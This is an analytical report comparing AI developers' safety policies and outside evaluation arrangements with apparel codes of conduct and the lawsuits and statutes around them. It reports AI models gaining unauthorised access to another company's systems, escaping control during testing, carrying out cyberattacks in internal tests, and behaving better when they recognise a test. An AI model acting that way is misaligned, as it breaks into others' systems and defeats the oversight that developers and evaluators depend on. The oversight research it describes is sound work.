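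### Anthropic's promise to pause

The history of Anthropic's policy shows how a developer can change a promise as it becomes harder to keep. The 2023 version defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

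The policy did affect what the company built. To meet the third level, Anthropic developed classifiers, filters that check users' questions and the model's answers and block content that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It activated these safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 and later credited the policy with making them a condition of launch.

Anthropic also loosened some of its requirements. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had once finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated the third-level safeguards, it also narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, saying that the weapons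 risk came mainly from many users getting past the filters, not from an employee stealing the model. Both explanations are reasonable, but the changes made the requirements easier to meet.

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.
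- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together. Instead, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's means.** Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

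Anthropic also argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so they would be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose.

### What replaced the promise

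The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly on automated research. Anthropic recommends that any developer that reaches the automated research threshold make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. In its own plan, Anthropic promises research projects that work towards that level of security, but does not promise to reach it.

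Anthropic must still delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second situation, Anthropic must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

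In exchange, the company committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the case on misaligned AI as a chain of numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. A later section lists ways the claims could be wrong, such as the models being better at recognising a test than the company believes.

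The reports sometimes include findings unfavourable to the company. In August Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributed the change to recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three Anthropic models had carried out during internal tests.

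Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. One goal was to build an internal system that found ways past its weapons filters at least as well as all participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A newer goal is to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

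### The case against the change

Stelling and colleagues had raised the main objections to this kind of revision before version 3.0 appeared. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. They also warned that if companies measure their own risk against their competitors', standards could fall across the industry as each company points to the others.

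Anthropic justified its change publicly and at length, so the first complaint has little force here. The second is harder to answer. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are carrying on, because a company is then most tempted to break it. Anthropic should expect a close race, yet version 3.0 does not require it to delay if even one of its close competitors is careless.

Anthropic replies that keeping the old promise in such a race would have reduced its influence without making anyone safer. Whether that is right depends on how rivals and governments would respond if a leading developer stopped, and no developer had tested this when Anthropic made the change. The company has also written that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 its chief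 executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. So a company can pause without a standing promise. But under the 2023 policy, outsiders could have predicted a pause and objected if it didn't come, whereas Anthropic alone decided when to make this one.

### The version now in force

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Some of the revisions strengthened outside control. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in the public version of the report. But the full report now goes to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read it.

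The company has had the most trouble defining the threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double its normal speed, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic gives an example in which developers normally use three times more computing power each year and make their methods three times more efficient, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one:

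9 × 9 = 81 times in a single year

Version 3.4 adds that progress must accelerate. If AI tools were doing much of the research but other factors kept overall progress level, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed.

In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version of the report and calculated from the company's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

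On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noted that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The company did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Deciding from forecasts has an advantage, since faster progress can be measured only after the research has happened. But readers cannot check the decision without seeing the forecasts.

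Once a model crosses this threshold, any Risk Report that covers it must go to at least one external reviewer if Anthropic has redacted so much that readers of the public version can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the past, outside evaluators mainly tested finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its public release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on whether staff monitor the model properly and what they do when it behaves badly, which a test of the model alone won't show. And a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than usual.

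METR was already reviewing parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but on terms that favoured the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked it entirely, but did neither. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had published two versions of its review of another section, the second of which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Outside comment could therefore influence what the company published even under the old terms.

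Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced a stronger arrangement. Six METR employees now work at the company with access similar to its own staff's, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

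METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, explained that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on them. Readers could learn what METR concluded and how much was missing, but they could not check much of the reasoning.

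OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with an agreed subject. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

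| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | Anthropic, voluntarily | OpenAI, voluntarily |
| How much access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed subject |
| Who publishes | METR, with no company veto | Each assessor, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Who can redact | Anthropic | OpenAI, for confidential information |

At least one assessor at OpenAI, Apollo Research, can also explain the limits of its work publicly. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Without it, people could easily mistake a narrow study with a reassuring result for a general endorsement of the company.

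Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise. He hoped that the pilot would lead to fuller access.

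Some critics doubt that even Anthropic's arrangement can restrain the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued a month before the October announcement that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

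Anthropic's policy deals with part of this problem. For formal external reviews of its Risk Reports, it excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and people who are related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone who works there. METR also showed, by publishing its calculation of 1.97, that it will publish a finding the company might not welcome. But Gyges's point about authority still stands. Unlike government examiners, whom a bank can't send home, METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and have no power to stop it from training or releasing a model.

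## When a company can be held in law to its own promises

A court may be able to make a company keep its published promises, whereas METR's staff cannot make Anthropic follow its safety policy. A company that breaks such a promise may have misled the public, broken a contract or violated a statute that requires it to follow its own policy. Plaintiffs have tried the first two arguments against companies that sell clothing. A San Francisco activist persuaded California's highest court that he could sue Nike for misleading the public, but factory workers failed to enforce Wal-Mart's code of conduct as a contract. The statute requiring companies to follow their own policies, California's SB 53, has applied to AI developers only since January 2026.

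### Nike's defence of its labour record

Nike answered the exposés of 1996 and 1997 with press releases and letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said that the workers who made its products earned on average double the local minimum wage, received free meals and health care, and worked in factories that obeyed local safety laws. It also bought full-page advertisements for Andrew Young's report, which had found no illegal or unsafe conditions. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike, alleging that these and other statements were false.

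Kasky relied on California's unfair competition law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and misleading advertising. Kennard (2002) explained for the majority of the state's Supreme Court in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* that a plaintiff only has to show that the public is likely to be deceived. At the time, anyone could sue on the public's behalf, even if they had never bought Nike's products. California's voters changed this in 2004, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property. Private plaintiffs can generally get only a court order or the return of money, while public prosecutors can also collect penalties. Kasky wanted Nike to give up what it had earned by misleading people and to run a publicity campaign to correct its statements.

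Nike replied that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected its statements because they were part of a public debate. American courts give advertising and other commercial speech less protection than political speech, and give misleading commercial speech none. A trial court accepted Nike's argument and dismissed the case in 1999, and an appeal court agreed the next year, according to *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Marc Kasky*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE.

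In May 2002 the state Supreme Court reversed these decisions by four to three. The majority found that Nike's statements were commercial speech because the company had made them to its customers, about its own operations, in order to sell its products. Nike could still argue about globalisation as freely as anyone else. But Kennard wrote that when a company makes factual claims about its own products or operations to protect its sales, "it must speak truthfully".

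The dissenters thought this was unfair to Nike, which could be sued for a factual mistake that its critics could make without much legal risk. One dissent in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* called "handicapping one side" of such a debate unconstitutional. The objection has some force, since a company with hundreds of suppliers could easily be wrong about one of them. But Nike was better able to check its claims than the people reading its letters, because it could send inspectors into the factories.

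The court did not decide whether Nike had said anything false. At that stage of a case, judges must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. A trial would have tested the allegations, but none took place.

### What the settlement changed

The US Supreme Court heard Nike's appeal in April 2003 and then declined to rule on it. That September Nike settled for $1.5 million, paid to the Fair Labor Association for factory monitoring and other workplace programmes. The Los Angeles Times' *Nike Settles Lawsuit Over Labor Claims* put Nike's annual revenue at $10.7 billion, so the settlement was about 0.014 per cent of a year's revenue.

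Both sides had reasons to end the case. Kasky said he was satisfied that Nike had improved its factories and accepted outside scrutiny, and his lawyer was pleased that the California ruling would stand. Nike's lawyer, Walter Dellinger, said the company would have to lose at trial and on appeal before it could take the free-speech question back to the US Supreme Court.

Nike then announced that it would not publish its 2002 responsibility report and would limit its public events and media interviews in California, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case* (2003). The committee and 39 other media organisations had warned the US Supreme Court that the California ruling would discourage companies from talking to reporters.

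Nike's silence lasted until 2005, when it published its factory list and a report that acknowledged continuing breaches of its code. This showed that the company could be candid with the ruling still in force. If anything, the report carried less legal risk than Nike's statements of the 1990s, because a company that admits its suppliers break the overtime rules is less likely to mislead anyone. The lawsuit may have encouraged this change, but campaigners had been demanding disclosure for years.

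Courts still use the ruling. Syfert's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc*, a record of later citations, lists a 2025 California appeal decision that cited the ruling for the point that Nike's claims about factory conditions were commercial speech.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's Office had supported Kasky, telling the state Supreme Court that the decision might affect the office's future cases, particularly those about advertising that promotes a company's image. On 16 November 2026 the current Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same unfair competition law. The suit came after experimental OpenAI models gained unauthorised access in July to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

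In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

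Bonta also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger or interference that affects the whole community. If this claim succeeds, a court could restrict the company's testing even if all its public statements were accurate.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company took the problem seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has tested the allegations yet.

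The allegation about internal policies may be the hardest to fit into the *Kasky* ruling. Breaking an internal rule does not in itself deceive the public, but it matters if OpenAI told people that it followed the rule, or described a safeguard that was not working. "We monitor our models constantly" is much easier to prove false than "We aim to monitor our models", because it is a factual claim that a court can compare with the company's records. OpenAI ran the tests itself, so it cannot defend itself by blaming a supplier, as Nike could.

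Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued five developers under the unfair competition law: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than money. As private plaintiffs, these groups may first have to show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property, a requirement that does not apply to Bonta.

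Bonta had earlier negotiated an agreement with OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists among the company's concessions a promise that "safety will be prioritized". Universities had used their clothing licences in much the same way, by setting conditions on something companies wanted.

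### The workers who sued Wal-Mart

Wal-Mart wrote its code, "Standards for Suppliers", in 1992 and included it in its supply contracts. In 2005 workers from suppliers' factories in countries including China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued the company in California. They alleged that only 8 per cent of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, that it pressed inspectors to write favourable reports, and that its low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break the code. In 2009 a federal appeal court dismissed the case, *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, even though it assumed that the allegations were true.

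The workers had no contract with Wal-Mart. They argued mainly that they were third-party beneficiaries, people who can enforce a contract between others because the parties intended to give them that right. The person named in a life insurance policy, for example, can claim the money without having signed it. The workers relied on the code's statement that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection".

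Judge Gould, writing for the court, noted that this sentence came under the heading "Right of Inspection". The code let Wal-Mart cancel orders if a supplier broke the rules, but set no consequence for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. The court concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without accepting a duty to do so. The suppliers had promised Wal-Mart decent conditions, but if the workers could enforce that promise at all, they would have to sue the factories.

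The workers' other arguments failed too:

- They argued that Wal-Mart was their joint employer. The court replied that setting prices, quality and deadlines is not day-to-day control over someone's work.
- They argued that Wal-Mart had been negligent. The court found that its inspections were voluntary and did not create a duty to protect anyone.
- They argued that Wal-Mart had unfairly profited from their mistreatment. The court considered the connection between a buyer and its suppliers' workers too remote.

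The decision shows how much depends on a contract's wording. Under the Bangladesh Accord, brands made their promises directly to unions and agreed to arbitration, so the unions could bring claims that Wal-Mart's code did not allow. Wal-Mart had no obvious reason to offer such terms voluntarily.

The workers' lawyers had seen the weakness of relying on contract alone. *This Month's Challenge*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, describes a second part of the complaint, which alleged that Wal-Mart had deceived the American public about its conduct. This claim was close to Kasky's, but it would mainly have protected shoppers. A successful false advertising case might have made Wal-Mart correct its publicity without getting the factory workers any back pay.

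### A statute that makes developers follow their own policies

People who read an AI developer's safety framework on its website would probably have the same difficulty as the Wal-Mart workers, because they have no contract with the company. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes compliance a legal duty by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

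The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and protection against theft. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, summed up the requirement as adopting a safety plan of your choice and being honest about it.

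A company that does not follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines. Employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks can report violations to the Attorney General's office, and the law protects them from retaliation. This may be the most useful provision for enforcement, since most breaches would happen out of public view.

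A developer may change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A company can therefore lawfully weaken a promise as long as it does so openly and doesn't break the promise first.

The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. If keeping a promise would delay a model's release and cost the company $10 million in profit, breaking it would save $9 million even if the company were certain to pay the full fine for one violation. Bad publicity or a broader lawsuit might change that calculation.

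The duty to report incidents also has gaps. A developer must generally report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury, although the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and greatly increases the danger. A model could break into another company's computers without meeting either condition. OpenAI itself argued that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

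### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In September 2026 it alleged at least three violations, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which the law requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign a risk tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them.

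OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given GPT-6 Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project replied that this framework has no assessment for loss of control.

This allegation is easier to check than most, because anyone can look for the tiers in the documents that OpenAI published with each model. OpenAI might argue that it assigned the tiers internally, but that might not be enough, because SB 53 also requires a developer to publish summaries of its framework assessments when it releases a new model. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

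The Midas Project's earlier complaint, in February, concerned a disputed phrase in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had rated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a "high" cyber risk. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said the model could not do. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI also had no definitive test for that kind of independence and relied on indirect ones.

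Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. Whoever is right, the company was able to use its own unclear wording as a defence.

Bonta's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. The title page of his November complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws but not the new statute, SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in such a case, because the unfair competition law lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another law as unfair competition.

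### The European directive

The European Union has made supplier codes part of a wider legal duty. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental harms in their supply chains and take appropriate steps against them. A company must have a code of conduct and, where appropriate, must ask its direct suppliers to promise by contract to follow it, check that they do, and change its own purchasing practices. The directive sets out the harms a company must address, whether or not its code mentions them, whereas SB 53 mostly lets a developer decide what it has to do.

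The EU narrowed the directive in early 2026, before it had applied to any company. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and they have until July 2029 to comply. The amendments capped fines at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is still €45 million for a company just above the threshold. They also removed the common EU rule that would have let victims sue for damages. A factory worker with a complaint like the one against Wal-Mart will have to depend on the national law that applies to the case.

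### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

A company can respond to the risk of a lawsuit by keeping its promises or by making promises that are harder to break. Its options vary from law to law.

| Law | What counts as a breach | Who can enforce it | How a company can reduce its risk without behaving better |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's unfair competition law | Misleading the public | Public prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who lost money or property | Publish fewer facts about itself |
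| Contract | Breaking a duty in the agreement | The other party or an intended beneficiary | Reserve rights instead of accepting duties |
| SB 53 | Not following its own framework, or misleading people about it | California's Attorney General | Write a weaker or vaguer framework |
| EU directive, as amended | Not taking appropriate steps against harm | National regulators, and victims where national law allows | Rely on suppliers' promises and audits, though these may not be enough |

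Nike's withheld report is the clearest example of a company retreating from disclosure because of a lawsuit, although Nike resumed publishing within two years of the settlement. California's SB 53 requires covered developers to publish a framework, so they cannot stay silent, but it does less to prevent vague wording. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, among other choices in carrying out the law. Its decision may matter elsewhere, because New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules.

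It is too early to say whether SB 53 has made AI developers more cautious about what they promise. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. The timing is consistent with such an effect, but legal liability was not among the three reasons the company gave. Stelling and colleagues also found that vague wording was common before the law existed.

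OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, while its Governance Framework focuses on specific legal obligations. Keeping the two apart could help the company argue that its more ambitious promises are not enforceable. But the Governance Framework also contains a promise that the older Preparedness Framework lacks, to assess every new model for loss of control. Its four categories match those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it was also meant to address. Outside rules seem to have led OpenAI to promise more, and the promise was specific enough for the Midas Project to notice that the tiers were missing.

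## Which apparel lessons carry over to AI developers

AI developers have had safety policies for just over three years, too short a time to show how well they work. Clothing brands have had codes of conduct for more than thirty, so their record is tempting as evidence. Maria Eitel, who became Nike's first vice-president of corporate responsibility in 1998, drew on it in *Corporate Responsibility in the Age of AI* in 2023. She credited Nike's later changes to outside pressure combined with internal commitment, and warned that AI would not allow as much time as Nike's slow-moving crisis had.

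*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) cited the supplier contracts of Nike, Apple and Walmart as examples of private regulation. Few writers have since checked which of the clothing industry's problems AI developers share, so most of the parallels between the two industries are untested inferences.

### A rule that binds its author

Brands wrote codes that suited them, usually leaving out a living wage. In *The brand I consider buying claims to be sweatshop-free*, the Clean Clothes Campaign still objects that each brand sets its own standards and that no court can enforce them. This lesson carries over almost unchanged to AI developers, who also choose their own thresholds and can rewrite them.

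*Beyond Training* (2026) rated mechanisms for governing AI under four scenarios and found industry self-regulation the weakest. Only that scenario ruled out any mechanisms, and the three it ruled out all depend on a trusted outside verifier. This result follows partly from the study's definition of self-regulation, which excluded independent certification.

Clothing brands write codes for their suppliers, whereas AI developers write policies for themselves. This avoids some weaknesses of clothing codes, because a developer has the authority to put safeguards in place itself and has no suppliers passing work to unapproved subcontractors. But it also removes the most effective penalty, the threat of losing a major customer. Gap used that threat to get its suppliers to improve. A developer that breaks its own policy seldom has a single customer with that much power over it.

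The closest counterpart in clothing is probably a brand's promise to restrain its own buyers, and brands kept those promises poorly. Nike's buyers were slow to act on labour grades, and Bangladeshi factory managers said they got no help with repairs even though Accord brands had promised it in a contract.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a similar warning from aviation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recounts that Boeing certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself. Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers.

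### Evaluators who depend on access

Factory auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid them. AI evaluators have partly avoided this problem. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and cover the cost of running them.

Evaluators also depend on AI developers for access. Brundage and colleagues argued in January 2026 that evaluators who want to see a company's next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would annoy the company. Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know this pressure well, but they would also gain from a bigger market for audits.

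Access has improved, at least for METR. In April 2025, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had relatively little time to test two new OpenAI models. Less than a year later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

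In the Gujarat trial, a central fund paid the pollution auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggested similar funding sources for AI audits, including insurers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator, but thought there was too little evidence to choose among them. The trial's random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy, because it requires many qualified firms. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist evaluators of frontier AI safety employ only a few hundred people full-time.

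### Better documents

Nike's suppliers did better on its paperwork-heavy audit than in its overall grades. An AI developer could likewise get a better score from Stelling and colleagues by rewriting its framework without changing how it tests a model. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has done this, because they have no second measure of conduct, like Nike's grades, to compare with the documents. Stelling and colleagues concluded that current frameworks may be better suited to improving a company's internal practice than to holding it to account.

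Auditors can also approve a developer's best-known model but miss a riskier one that only its staff or a particular customer uses, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness." A brand makes much the same mistake when it audits its main factory but not the workshop that does the extra sewing.

### Rivals in place of low prices

Low prices and late design changes pushed factories into breaking codes, while AI developers face pressure from competitors. An opinion piece in Fortune (2023) argued that OpenAI and Microsoft had put winning ahead of ethics when they launched ChatGPT, although OpenAI had held back an earlier GPT model over fears of misuse. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is stronger evidence of this pressure, because the company itself cited competition as one reason.

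This pressure may be greater than anything the brands faced. Roughly speaking, a company gives in to campaigners when:

Expected cost of holding out > expected cost of giving in

Apparel brands could give in to campaigners at a fairly small cost that was easy to estimate, such as higher wages for the workers who sewed university sweatshirts. A developer that holds back its best model could lose its position in the industry, and the maximum cost of that is hard to estimate. Campaigners would therefore need to threaten a developer with much larger losses.

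A supplier with a thin margin may be unable to meet both the code and the brand's deadline. AI developers have an advantage here because they set their own release dates. Anthropic used that freedom in its November pause.

### When public attention fades

Richard Locke concluded from a decade of research that pressure from campaigners was essential to getting companies to act, according to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Codes and audits then improved conditions, but progress levelled off between 50 and 60 on a scale where 100 means full compliance. Some brands also accepted weaker rules over time, as most of the Alliance's members did when they moved to Nirapon.

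AI policies have softened too, but Anthropic did not cite fading attention as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. The disclosure rules in California's SB 53 also make it easier to notice when a developer weakens its policy. Stelling and colleagues had complained that without a published record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

### Rare harms and unreliable witnesses

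A factory may underpay its workers every week, and the workers can describe what happened. Researchers could therefore compare tens of thousands of audits, and the Worker Rights Consortium could start from workers' complaints. The worst harms that AI policies address may happen once or never, and some would be irreversible. This makes self-written policies less reliable, since a developer could go years without finding out that its safeguards are poor. Eitel warned in Washington Monthly in 2023 that there would be no chance to "retrofit the AI industry".

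Rana Plaza is a better comparison for AI than underpayment, because a building can stand for years before it collapses. The Accord's engineers identified dangerous buildings before another collapse by looking for overloaded floors and lockable exits. AI developers also have warning signs, such as the losses of control during testing described in California's complaint against OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend learning from near-misses, as safety engineers do in aviation and nuclear power.

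Witnesses are a harder problem because, although a developer's employees can report what they see, most of the people at risk work elsewhere and see nothing. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from court rulings on sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments. The sentencing software was simple enough for outsiders to assess if its owner disclosed how it worked, but Rost argued that even full access to the weights and training logs is not enough to assess the most capable models.

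A leaked audit exposed the toxic fumes at Tae Kwang Vina, but a leaked AI test result could be misleading if the model detected the test and behaved differently because of it. Rost was the only rater of the six cases and acknowledged that they cannot show whether the pattern is due to more capable AI or weaker institutions.

### Few developers and few standards

The Fair Labor Association's monitors reach only a small share of factories each year, but so few companies build the most capable AI models that evaluators could work at all of them year-round. This could make AI policies more reliable than clothing codes if the developers let the evaluators in. However, one careless developer can do great harm even if the others behave well. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued in a piece for Stanford HAI that company codes "don't amount to much" unless they become industry-wide practice.

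A small industry can sometimes police itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes American nuclear power as an unusually effective example. Accidents had brought a public and regulatory backlash against whole national industries, so each operator had a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. The operators' safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has close links to their mutual insurer, once got two top executives at a plant owner dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. That tactic needed a regulator with real power, and the study stresses the government's role. AI developers might also suffer for one another's accidents, but they do not yet have an equivalent regulator.

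They also lack agreed standards. The Accord's inspectors could compare a factory with Bangladesh's building code. A reader commenting on *Seeking paid case studies on standards* wrote that no one really knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, and that experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. Self-written policies are less reliable as a result, because a developer and its critics can read the same test results and honestly disagree about whether the developer kept its promise.

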